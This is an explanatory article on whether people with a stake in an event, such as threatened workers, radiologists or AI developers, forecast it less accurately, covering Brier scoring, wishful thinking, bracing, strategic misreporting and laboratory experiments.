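# Do people forecast threats to their own position less accurately?

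## What stake-driven bias is and how to detect it

Stake-driven bias is systematic error in a forecast that occurs because the forecaster stands to gain or lose from the event. Psychologists have studied a related tendency, that people expect what they want, since the 1930s. Economists encountered the problem when they tried to pay people for honest predictions. The bias matters most when the people who know the most about an event also have the most to gain or lose from it.

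A warehouse worker fills in a survey that asks for the percent chance that she will lose her job in the next twelve months. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets X-rays and other scans, tells a journalist how soon software will do that work without doctors. An engineer at an AI company estimates the chance that its model will cause serious harm, for a report the company will publish on the model's risks. Each of them knows things that outsiders do not, and each would lose something if the event happened. The worker would lose her wages, the radiologist would lose a profession that took years to enter, and the engineer would perhaps lose a product, valuable shares and a good opinion of the work.

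Stake-driven bias is forecast error caused by what the forecaster stands to gain or lose if the event happens, whether income, status or identity. The error can run in either direction, since people may play down a threat to themselves or exaggerate it out of fear. The different kinds of stake are hard to separate. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. She may resist the news because she enjoys the drink, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is. Some psychologists hold that material interests distort judgment only to the extent that they affect a person's self-image, but this is still unsettled.

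### Scoring a forecast

Vague forecasts escape checking, so researchers prefer probabilities. A set of probabilities has good calibration if events happen as often as the forecaster stated: of all the events that received 30%, about three in ten occur. The usual measure of accuracy goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for rain forecasts. In the modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

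Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible result, and lower is better.

Suppose a bank puts ten branches under review. Staff who work in the branches and outsiders with no tie to the bank estimate the probability that each branch will close within a year. Both groups agree on which five branches look weak, but the outsiders give each of these a 60% chance of closing and the staff give 30%. For the five sounder branches, the outsiders say 20% and the staff 10%. A year later, three of the weak branches and one of the sounder ones have closed.

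The outsiders' squared errors on the weak branches are 0.4² = 0.16 for each of the three that closed and 0.6² = 0.36 for each of the two that survived, which add up to 1.20. On the sounder branches, they are 0.64 for the one that closed and 0.04 for each of the four that survived, which add up to 0.80. The total is 2.00, and dividing by the ten branches gives a Brier score of 0.20. The staff's squared errors add up to 1.65 on the weak branches and 0.85 on the sounder ones, so their score is 0.25. The last column of the table shows a second, imaginary staff who are frightened instead of hopeful.

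| | Closed | Outsiders | Staff | Frightened staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weak branches | 3 of 5 | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Five sounder branches | 1 of 5 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| All ten (average forecast) | 4 of 10 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

How bad is 0.25? One comparison comes from the outside view, which means forecasting a case from how often similar cases turned out that way. A person who knew only that four branches in ten close, and who therefore said 40% every time, would have scored 0.24. The staff could tell the weak branches from the sound ones and still did slightly worse than someone who could not. Brier made the same kind of comparison for ten forecasts of rain, in a period when it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a flat 30% on every occasion. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures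 are double the modern ones.)

The frightened staff and the hopeful staff have the same Brier score, though the frightened staff overstated the danger by 20 percentage points on average and the hopeful staff understated it by 20. The score measures the size of errors but not their direction, so a study of stakes also has to report the signed gap between average forecast and actual frequency.

### Wishful thinking and what resembles it

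The bank's staff erred in the direction of their hopes, which suggests but does not establish that their hopes caused the error. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments on this question in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and found mixed results. They define desirability bias, or wishful thinking, as judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one dreads it. This causal definition distinguishes the bias from four things that are often mistaken for it.

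Stake-driven bias is a kind of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning that a person steers towards a welcome conclusion, within the limits of what they can justify. For example, someone who fails a test may decide that the test was unfair. Forecasts are a special case because they can eventually be compared with what happened. Krizan and Windschitl call this a verifiability constraint. People who know that their forecast will be checked have a reason to restrain their wishes, because they don't want to be badly wrong or badly disappointed. So the plentiful evidence that people bend their opinions of tests, arguments and themselves does not automatically apply to predictions. By the same logic, the restraint should be weaker for vague forecasts about the distant future, which nobody will ever check.

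Forecasts can be too optimistic without any wishful thinking. A person may underestimate the risk of a disease because no one has explained who catches it. A roulette player may overestimate a number's chances because of a mistaken belief that it is due. Some people give high percentages for good and bad events alike. Krizan and Windschitl counted overoptimistic forecasts as evidence of wishful thinking only if the researcher had varied how desirable the outcome was.

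Correlations between preference and expectation are common, and much of the popular belief in wishful thinking rests on them. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, while 73% of Hoover's expected Hoover to win. But a voter's knowledge of a candidate may shape both the preference and the forecast, or people may come to prefer the candidate who looks likely to win.

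People who have some control over an outcome have a legitimate reason to expect the one they want. A runner who wants to win a race will train harder, which improves her chances. Krizan and Windschitl excluded such cases from their review, but they are common in working life. A worker who dreads dismissal can retrain, accept a pay cut or make herself useful, so her dread may make her low estimate of the risk correct. An AI developer can likewise add safeguards or delay a release. Outsiders who forecast the same events lack this control, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

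### What people believe and what they report

Some distorted forecasts are sincere, meaning the person believes the figure and would bet on it. Others are strategic misreporting, where the person states a forecast that differs from their private belief because they benefit from doing so. These need different remedies. A promise of confidentiality may lead someone to reveal a belief they are hiding, but it won't correct the forecast of someone who has persuaded themselves it is right.

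Brier already worried that weather forecasters would choose numbers to please the scoring system, and one attraction of his score is that it rewards honesty. If a person privately believes that an event has probability p and reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it vanishes when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

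The proof, however, assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average score. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, discuss a "no-stakes condition", under which the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event. If experts do have such a stake, and don't value money in strict proportion to its amount, the probability they state can differ from what they believe, even when the researcher pays for accuracy.

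Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, worked out which way a stake biases a forecast. A risk-averse person who will receive a bonus if an event happens, and who also earns money for forecasting it accurately, would rather shift some of her forecasting income to the case where the event doesn't happen. She can do this by reporting a probability below her belief, which partly insures her against missing the bonus. To test this, Armantier and Treich recruited 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, for an experiment with two ten-sided dice, in which participants could in principle calculate the probability of every event. Some participants would receive a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs (about $4 or $18 then) if the event occurred. They reported significantly lower probabilities than participants without the bonus, whereas wishful thinking would have raised them.

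People under threat have the opposite incentive. If a researcher pays a worker for accuracy, and she will lose her wages if the event happens, she does best to overstate her risk, because the prize then comes in the year she needs it. A researcher could easily mistake her inflated forecast for anxiety. The effect is probably slight with the small prizes that surveys offer, but it shows that paying for accuracy does not by itself remove a stake's influence on a forecast.

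Reputation can influence forecasters more than prizes do. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public (the scientists were acquitted in 2015). Such a trial gives experts a motive to warn of disaster whatever the evidence. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters who predict a disaster get credit if it happens and no scrutiny if it doesn't.

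### Rival explanations in the field

Suppose a survey asks radiologists and computer scientists how likely radiologists are to be replaced, and the radiologists give a much lower figure. Researchers would need to rule out at least three other explanations before attributing the gap to the radiologists' stake.

The most obvious difference between forecasters is their information. Radiologists know what the job involves beyond reading images, and computer scientists know what is coming out of the laboratories. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin example to separate the sources of forecasting error. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. Someone who sees neither flip should say 25%, and someone who sees the first should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Both are unbiased because their forecasts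 average 25%, the true probability. A third person also sees the first flip but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 0% or 60%. This forecaster is biased because these forecasts average 30%.

Over many rounds, the ignorant and unbiased forecaster gets a Brier score of about 0.19, the informed and unbiased one 0.125, and the informed but biased one 0.13. The biased forecaster's inside knowledge improves the score more than the bias worsens it. People with a stake could therefore forecast more accurately than outsiders and still be biased, and comparing scores alone would not reveal it.

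Noise, meaning scatter in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, also makes stake-driven bias harder to detect. Satopää and colleagues applied their model to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers had improved accuracy through training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters, people with a top record in such tournaments. In each case, most of the gain came from reduced noise, even for the training that was meant to reduce bias. A poor Brier score among threatened workers may therefore reflect only careless or unpractised use of percentages.

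Selection into the job is harder to deal with. A medical student who believed ten years ago that software would soon read scans had good reason to choose another specialty, and a radiologist who came to believe it later may have left. The radiologists who remain to answer the survey are the ones who doubted it all along, so their scepticism led to their stake. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the general problem, called observational equivalence. People tend to want what they already believe, so prior belief and desire predict the same answers. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) makes a similar point about politics. Two people who disagree at a single moment may have started from different beliefs, drawn on different sources or reasoned in a distorted way, and the disagreement looks the same in each case.

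Respondents may also interpret the question differently. One may take "replace radiologists" to mean that hospitals stop employing them, another that software reads most routine scans. "Lose your job" may or may not include resigning under pressure. Two people with identical views of the future can therefore give very different numbers, and if interpretations vary with occupation, the difference will look like an effect of the stake. Hutmacher and colleagues complain that in much research on motivated reasoning, nobody can say what an unbiased answer would look like. Forecasts have an advantage here because they can be checked against what happens, but only if the survey clearly defines the event and its date.

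### Why one outcome proves little

A single outcome cannot separate bias from bad luck. A worker who put her risk of losing her job at 10% and then lost it may have been well calibrated, because one in ten people who give that estimate should lose their jobs. Another who said 80% out of dread did not judge well, even if she then lost her job. Satopää and colleagues consider it "arguably impossible" to tell bias from noise in the forecast of one event.

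Ten events are not much better. In the bank example, if the outsiders' figures of 60% and 20% were exactly the true probabilities and the branches closed independently, the staff, with their hopeful 30% and 10%, would still get the better Brier score about one time in four. Real closures are not independent. A recession or a takeover hits all the branches at once, so ten forecasts may carry little more information than two or three. The same applies to a thousand workers in one industry during one boom.

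Choosing which outcomes to examine can distort a comparison of forecasters more than luck does. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When they kept only the highest 5% of observations, the ranking flipped, with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. People make the same mistake when they look only at professions that technology destroyed and ask who saw it coming, or pick out threats that never materialised to mock those who raised them.

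### What an ideal test would need

The cleanest design would randomly assign who stands to lose. Information, selection and temperament would then be the same on average in those with a stake and those without, so a consistent difference between their forecasts would have to come from the stake. All forecasters would need to answer the same precisely worded questions about many separate events they could not influence. The researcher would score every forecast, whether or not anything dramatic happened, and report the direction of error as well as its size. To tell sincere bias from strategic misreporting, the design would also need to vary what people gain from their answers, for instance by collecting some forecasts in public and others in confidence.

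Researchers can also detect stake-driven bias by varying when people learn their stake. A rational learner should reach the same final belief regardless of the order in which two pieces of information arrive. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this with real US ballot propositions. They randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition, and told some of them their side before they read the evidence and others only afterwards. Among those told afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure than people arguing against. Among those told beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side apparently biased how people read the evidence. In a companion experiment, Little and Nunnari varied whether participants learned which party backed a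 measure before or after the arguments, and the order made no difference. Having to argue a case seems to bias judgment more than party loyalty does, though these were mostly judgments about policy, not forecasts.

Experimenters can randomly assign people a prize of a few dollars, but they cannot randomly assign them to a career in radiology or threaten them with dismissal. In field studies, researchers observe people whose careers are at stake, without random assignment. The nearest substitute is to follow the same people while their stake changes for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. For example, when a firm moves some employees out of a threatened department by seniority, researchers can check whether those employees' forecasts for the department change once their jobs no longer depend on it.

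## Why a stake might raise or lower a forecast

Theories differ on whether having a stake in an outcome raises or lowers a person's forecast of it. Some predict that people will play down a threat to their own position because it is unpleasant to think about. Others predict that people will exaggerate it, because a blow hurts less when they expect it or because overlooking a real danger does more harm than worrying about a false one. Suppose a warehouse worker's true chance of losing her job within a year is 30%. She might put it at 10% under the first kind of theory or 40% under the second, and a sceptic could explain either estimate without referring to her wishes.

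### Finding reasons for a welcome belief

Early social psychologists assumed that people believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics objected that people in every experiment on the subject might have reached flattering conclusions simply because these fitted what they already believed. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, replied with an account of how a wish could affect reasoning.

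She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to be rational, and look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But they recall the facts and choose the rules of inference that favour the conclusion they want, without noticing that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. The warehouse worker may remember that rumours of closure came to nothing three years ago and that her supervisor praised her last month. Both memories are accurate, but she doesn't think of the two nearby warehouses that installed robots.

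Some of the best evidence for this biased search comes from Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong, who led some students to believe that introverts do better and others that extraverts do. Students told that introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times they had behaved like introverts. But in a related experiment, extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been told was desirable. Kunda concludes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". However, the students were judging themselves rather than making forecasts that events could contradict.

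If people can bias a forecast only as far as they can justify it, the bias should be larger when the evidence or the question is vague. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, and less so when a researcher defines the trait. By analogy, a worker can more easily stay hopeful if a survey asks whether automation will "affect" her job than if it asks whether her employer will dismiss her by December.

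Wanting to be accurate should reduce the bias, but Kunda gives reasons to expect only modest help. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer errors, but only if they were told this before they saw the information. Wanting to be right also doesn't help people who don't know a better method. A survey that offers a worker money for accuracy may therefore come too late, after she has spent months paying attention to the reassuring news.

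### Trading comfort against accuracy

Economists have modelled the same idea as a trade-off between the benefits of holding a belief and the worse decisions that result from protecting it. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as goods that people value both for comfort and for their usefulness, since confidence helps people persevere and convince others. People protect these beliefs by avoiding information, as when those at risk of Huntington's disease decline a free and accurate test, or by failing to revise their views after bad news.

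In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) assume that people hold, without consciously choosing them, the beliefs that make them happiest on average over their lives. Optimism brings pleasure now, but decisions based on it do harm later. Their central result is that a little optimism nearly always makes a person happier overall, because the pleasure begins at once and a slight error does very little harm.

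A simplified version, meant only as an illustration, shows why. Let p be the true chance of the bad event and q the chance that the person believes. She gains comfort c for each unit by which she lowers her belief, and pays a cost k(q − p)² for being wrong. She is best off with the q that maximises

c(p − q) − k(q − p)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = p − c/(2k)

For the warehouse worker, with p = 0.30, c = 0.2 and k = 0.5, belief settles at 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, a third of the true risk. By moving from 30% to 29%, she gains 0.002 in comfort and loses only 0.00005 from being less accurate. The loss grows with each further step, and moving from 10% to 9% would lose her slightly more than she gained.

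The worker's bias grows as she dreads the outcome more, and if c rises to 0.3 she puts her risk at zero. Her bias shrinks when errors do more harm, so with k = 1 and the original c she puts her risk at 20%. A larger stake can raise both c and k, because people dread losing a well-paid job more than a badly paid one, and being unprepared for the loss also costs them more. If c and k both double, the forecast stays at 10%. The models therefore imply that bias is greatest where the outcome is dreadful and the forecast makes little difference to what the person does, which isn't necessarily where people have the most to lose. Nearly everyone who fills in a survey is in that position, as is a worker who can't retrain or move.

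Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, use a model of the same form and divide the cost of error into two parts. One is the money that the person loses by being wrong. The other is the mental effort of believing something that the evidence contradicts, which is greater when the evidence is clear. Ambiguous evidence therefore allows more wishful thinking. The division also suggests why paying for accuracy might do little. If 0.45 of the worker's k of 0.5 is mental effort and only 0.05 is money, doubling the money moves her forecast from 10% to about 12%. (In their own experiments, higher pay reduced wishful thinking only in a task where people could get clearer evidence by working harder.)

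Models that define the cost of distorting beliefs differently make different predictions. *Wishful Thinking Is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) shows that beliefs tilt towards liked outcomes under a wide family of cost functions. Under one of these functions, the shift in a yes-or-no forecast is proportional to p(1 − p), so a person distorts an even chance far more than a near certainty. In a later model, from *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025), people can distort their beliefs without penalty up to a limit, but no further. If the worker can ignore the worst 20% of her possible futures, and losing her job makes up the worst 30%, she disregards 20 of those 30 points and is left with 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Paying her for accuracy would change nothing unless it moved the limit. This is closer to Kunda's view that people distort their beliefs as far as they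 can justify, rather than until the penalty becomes too high.

Bénabou and Tirole predict that the more a person has invested in something she cannot sell or transfer, such as specialised skills, the stronger her motive to believe it will keep its value. On this account, a radiologist with a decade of training should resist bad news about her profession more than a temporary worker who could change employers next week would resist bad news about his.

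Such a belief can also make the threatened outcome worse. Brunnermeier and Parker cite a model by Akerlof and Dickens in which people who take jobs in a hazardous industry later persuade themselves that the work is safe, so they may not invest in protective equipment.

Denial may spread among colleagues too. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, it can spread when one person's denial hurts the others. If managers of a failing firm carry on as usual, the losses mount and the truth becomes harder to face, so more of the staff deny it. Bénabou and Tirole call this "mutually assured delusion". They expect it mainly in groups whose members share a fate and have few ways to leave, and when the disaster is rare but severe. Averaging many employees' forecasts would then not help much, because they would all be wrong in the same direction.

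### Expecting the worst

People also lower their expectations to protect themselves, which psychologists call bracing. The usual explanation is that bad news hurts more when it is a surprise. Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd describe a study in which students estimated their exam score four times, starting a month before the exam, and became less optimistic as the result drew near. According to *On Averting Negative Emotion*, such predictions go from too high to too low, so bracing can overcorrect earlier optimism.

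Bracing fits into the worked formula with one more term. Suppose that the blow, if it comes, hurts less by b for each unit by which the person has raised her belief. This benefit arrives only if the event happens, so its expected value is p × b per unit, and the formula becomes

q = p − (c − pb)/(2k)

Suppose b is 0.4, the other numbers are unchanged, and the worker's true risk stays at 30% throughout. A year before the announcement, she says 22%. A rosy belief is worth less to her as the announcement nears, because she has less time to enjoy the comfort it brings. By the eve of the announcement c might fall to 0.02, and she then says 40%. Studies that question people at different times before the event could therefore find opposite biases in the same workforce.

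The evidence broadly fits this pattern. *Bracing for Loss* mentions an experiment in which only the final-year students who would be looking for jobs straight after graduation lowered their estimates. Jarrett (2017), in *As news approaches, even optimists brace for the worst*, reports that people brace more when the outcome is severe and personally relevant. But severity should also increase the temptation to hope, which makes the direction of bias hard to predict. Bracing also seems to need time or a real concern, since *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations* found no bracing in a controlled gambling task that tracked expectations over about 12 seconds.

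It is doubtful whether bracing works. Kalokerinos (2022), in *Ready for the Worst*, found that feeling bad before a stressful event did not reduce its emotional impact, and had emotional downsides of its own. This casts doubt on the benefit b more than on the behaviour, since people may expect the worst because they think, perhaps mistakenly, that it will protect them.

People can also become alarmed after a shock. *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* describes a survey of Polish students one week after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. They thought themselves more likely than other people to get radiation sickness, whereas people usually expect misfortune to happen to others. The most pessimistic students did more to protect themselves, for instance by staying indoors and drinking iodine solution. Californians were similarly pessimistic after the 1989 earthquake,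 but they were optimistic again when researchers repeated the study three months later. Workers surveyed in the week after a round of redundancies might therefore show alarm that would fade within a few months.

### When a missed threat costs more than a false alarm

A worker who prepares for a dismissal that never comes wastes some evenings on job applications, but if she fails to prepare and the dismissal comes, she may lose her home. When a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to react to weak signs of danger. If a miss is ten times as harmful, she should prepare whenever the risk exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%.

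When missing a threat would do serious harm, it can make sense to prepare for a 15% risk, but not to forecast it at 50%. The theory that predicts too much alarm claims that the harm from a miss also raises people's estimate of the probability. Error management theory, from evolutionary psychology, holds that natural selection built such biases into human judgment as fixed tendencies. Rigoli (2023), in *The intervention bias*, proposes that the mind unconsciously weighs the consequences of error afresh in each situation, then adopts whichever hypothesis has the better expected consequences.

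In this model a stake can raise or lower a forecast. Rigoli compares the head of an oil company with an ordinary member of the public. Accepting that climate change is real, and the policies that go with it, would be expensive for the executive, who is therefore more likely to deny it. For people who would suffer from an unchecked threat and could do something about it, denial is the more harmful mistake, so they should overestimate the danger. Rigoli therefore predicts that people will think a social problem more likely if they believe that society can act on it. A forecaster concerned only with accuracy should think it less likely, because if action could cut the chance of a disaster from 90% to 50%, the overall chance is lower than if nothing could be done.

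To test this, Rigoli surveyed 200 people in South Africa about economic crisis, income inequality and violent crime, and 200 in Britain about these and four more problems, including pandemics and war. Participants rated how likely each problem was in the coming years, how bad it would be, and how much people's political decisions affect whether it happens. In both countries, those who thought political decisions mattered more also thought the problems more likely. The link was weak in South Africa, where rated likelihood was 0.08 steps higher for each extra step of believed influence, and it was absent for economic crisis. In Britain the difference was about a quarter of a step, and the link appeared for all seven problems. People who rated the problems as worse also tended to rate them as more likely.

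Rigoli concludes that people "overpredict" problems that society can act on, but the surveys did not compare any forecast with what happened, so they cannot show that anyone predicted too much. Rigoli acknowledges that they also cannot show what caused the link. Someone who thinks politicians are incompetent may reasonably answer both that politicians' decisions matter a great deal and that a crisis is coming. An earlier experiment that Rigoli cites gives better support. In it, people became more likely to believe in climate change after reading how geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate) might help to cope with it. But the reading may have worked by making the threat easier to accept for people who dislike limits on industry.

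### Gaining from the threat, and saying what pays

Some people gain if the bad event happens. Bénabou and Tirole mention an investor who has bet against a project and therefore tends to believe bad news about it. For such people, c in the worked formula is negative. With c = −0.2, a person with no other motive would put the 30% risk at 50%.

More commonly, people gain when others believe in the threat, whether or not it happens. A consultant who offers retraining courses sells more of them if workers fear automation, and a campaign group or research centre may raise more money for an alarming problem than for a mild one. For this reason, AI developers and AI safety researchers may have opposite stakes. The first effect of such incentives is strategic misreporting. A union official negotiating redundancy pay has reason to call a closure likely, and a manager who wants staff to stay until the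 last day has reason to call it unlikely, even if both privately put the chance at 30%.

But people may come to believe a forecast they first gave to persuade others. Bénabou and Tirole note that conviction makes people more persuasive, and that some evolutionary theorists think humans became able to deceive themselves for this reason. A manager who has spent months reassuring the staff may end up believing the reassurances, and would then no longer give the 30% figure even if promised confidentiality.

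### Honest disagreement

The strongest rival to all these theories is that people reason properly from different starting points. Suppose the warehouse worker has lived through many "strategic reviews" that led to nothing, and puts the chance of closure at 5%. An outside analyst, who has read about automation across the industry, says 30%. Both then learn that consultants have visited the site, which is three times as likely if the owners plan to close it than if they don't. By the rules of probability, the worker should move to 14% and the analyst to 56%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 points to more than 40, and an observer could easily mistake the worker's lower forecast for denial.

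The rival explanation can also explain why ambiguity matters. When evidence is weak, a rational person stays close to what she believed before seeing it, so groups with different histories will disagree most where the evidence is poorest. Motivated reasoning leads to the same prediction.

Even when people respond more to good news than to bad, the reason is open to dispute. In a study by Wiswall and Zafar that Bénabou and Tirole cite, students learned what graduates earn. Those who had underestimated average earnings raised their forecasts of their own income by $347 for each $1,000 of error, while those who had overestimated them cut theirs by only $159. This difference may reflect a preference for good news, but Engelmann and colleagues note that critics have explained a similar asymmetry in forecasts of future life events as ordinary updating.

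Bénabou and Tirole suggest some signs of a motivated belief. It shifts in whichever direction suits the person, provokes anger when challenged, and persists despite education. For the last sign, they cite the legal scholar Dan Kahan's finding that people who did best on tests of reasoning were less likely to explain away evidence on neutral questions, but more likely to do so on climate change and gun control. That sign is unreliable, though, because Hutmacher and colleagues list some studies in which better reasoners were less biased and others that found no stable differences between individuals.

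A more direct approach is to measure wishes and prior beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its results and others not. Both their wishes and their prior beliefs affected their judgments. This doesn't fully separate the two, since people may have formed their beliefs to suit their wishes. Beliefs can also shape wishes. In a 1960 experiment that Kunda reviews, the researcher persuaded people that an event was likely, and they came to find it more desirable.

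Rational updating is hard to rule out unless stakes are randomly assigned. If threatened workers in many unconnected firms underestimated their risk year after year, their prior beliefs would have to be wrong, but perhaps only because they were out of date. The table shows how the theories differ on the points that researchers can vary or observe.

| Theory | Direction of error | If errors cost more | If the evidence is more ambiguous |
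|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Too little alarm about unwelcome events | Less bias, if people want accuracy before they see the evidence and know a better method | More bias |
| Comfort against accuracy | Too little alarm | Less bias, but no change if distortion is free up to a limit | More bias |
| Bracing | Too much alarm, mainly just before the news | Less bias | No clear prediction |
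| Missed threats cost more than false alarms | Too much alarm, mainly where action could help | More alarm if only misses become costlier | More bias |
| Gaining from the threat | Too much alarm | Less bias | More bias |
| Strategic misreporting | Whichever direction pays | Reports move closer to private beliefs | More misreporting, since nobody can prove the forecaster wrong |
| Rational updating | Either, depending on prior beliefs and evidence | More effort to find evidence, with no particular direction | Forecasts stay closer to prior beliefs, so groups differ more |

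## Laboratory tests of wishful forecasting

In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign who gains and who loses from an event, which rules out most other explanations for a difference between the two groups' forecasts. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1950s, mostly with packs of cards, and economists later added price charts and electric shocks. In many of these experiments, having a stake biases people's answers toward the outcome they want. In others it has no effect or the opposite effect, and the results depend heavily on how the researcher words the question.

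### Yes-or-no predictions and percentages

In 1951 the psychologist Marks showed children packs of cards and told them what share of each pack were picture cards. Drawing a picture won the child a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child really expected a picture. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Two years later Irwin repeated the experiment with university students and found a much smaller gap. Over all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

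Krizan and Windschitl collected experiments of this kind for their 2007 review. They searched databases of psychology papers and dissertations and asked the members of two academic societies for unpublished work. Only 17 reports met their criteria: the experiment had to vary how much people wanted an outcome beyond their control, and people had to be asked for a prediction, a likelihood estimate or a bet.

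For yes-or-no predictions in games of chance, the review combined 12 samples with 841 people and arrived at an odds ratio of 2.26. This figure compares the odds that people predict an event when they want it with the odds when they don't. If 40% of people predict a marked card that would lose them money, an odds ratio of 2.26 means that about 60% predict one that would win them money. (Krizan and Windschitl left out Marks's children, whose result was far larger than any other.)

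When researchers asked for a numerical probability or a confidence rating instead, the bias disappeared. Across nine samples with 286 people, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, and half of the effects were pessimistic. There were exceptions, including an experiment in which hungry participants who could win a hamburger were more confident than well-fed ones that they would draw the winning card.

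The review also covers a few experiments on more realistic events, such as darts matches and trivia contests, where nobody could calculate the odds. Participants in all of them estimated probabilities, and across five samples with 409 people the average bias was small but statistically significant, at 0.20. Results varied widely between experiments. In two darts experiments, people arbitrarily assigned to teams rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, so the errors cancelled out.

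Yes-or-no answers and percentages can differ even when they come from the same belief. If half the cards in a pack are marked, most people know that the chance of drawing a marked card is 50%, and say so when asked for a number. When they have to answer yes or no, neither answer is more likely to be right, so they may as well give the one they hope for. The bias in yes-or-no predictions was largest for these packs, with an odds ratio of 4.26 against 2.55 for packs with one marked card in ten, though the differences between packs were not statistically significant. In *The Desirability Bias In Predictions*, Windschitl and colleagues argued that people are often realistic about likelihoods but guess in the direction of their hopes when the choice seems arbitrary, which they called biased guessing.

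Card packs are a special case because the experimenter supplies the odds. Park, Windschitl and colleagues used a real basketball game instead in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*. They assigned each of 269 students to one of the teams by coin toss and promised a candy bar if that team won. The students watched a video that stopped ten seconds before the end, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Some then predicted which team would win, and the others said which team was more likely to win. Although the two questions are logically the same, 75% of the students who made a prediction picked their own team, compared with 49% of those who judged likelihood.

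Most of the difference came from students assigned to the white team, which looked slightly less likely to win. Among them, 74% of those asked to predict the winner chose white, but only 31% of those asked which team was more likely to win did. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern using an obstacle race. Among people assigned to the runner in second place, 82% of those asked for a prediction said he would win, while 44% of those asked which runner was more likely to win named him.

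Park and colleagues think that people hear a request for a prediction as partly a request for a hunch. They asked 101 people to imagine a co-worker's question about a football match, and these people rated "which team will win?" as modestly closer to asking for a hunch than "which team is more likely to win?". Wishes also affected judgments of likelihood. In the obstacle race, about two-thirds of the people who judged which runner was more likely to win favoured their own, when an unbiased group would have done so about half the time.

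Experts can also predict things that they think unlikely. Park and colleagues cite research in which many industry specialists predicted success for exploratory petroleum wells to which they gave less than a 30% chance. A survey may therefore find more denial if it asks workers whether they will lose their jobs than if it asks them for the percentage chance. Likewise, a radiologist who says that software will never replace the profession might put the risk well above zero if asked for a number.

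### Mixed results with money

In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Mayraz tried to measure the bias in a setting closer to financial decisions. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Students in the role of Farmers earned more if the price turned out high, and Bakers earned more if it turned out low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy. Both roles saw the same charts, but the Farmers predicted significantly higher prices, and the gap was wider on charts where students felt less certain.

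Mayraz checked whether this result came from biased guessing, in which students who thought the task hopeless simply wrote down the price they wanted. If so, the less confident students should have been more biased. Instead, students who were confident in their predictions, and those who believed that market prices are predictable, were more biased than the rest.

*Farmers and Bakers*, by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, returned to Mayraz's design about ten years later. According to Engelmann and colleagues, it did not replicate the bias and found apparent pessimism instead. Hedging may be part of the reason. As in the dice experiment in Burkina Faso, participants who stand to gain money from an event can partly insure themselves by forecasting against it. Mayraz had recognised that hedging would work against his result, so his participants were either less inclined to hedge or more prone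 to wishful thinking.

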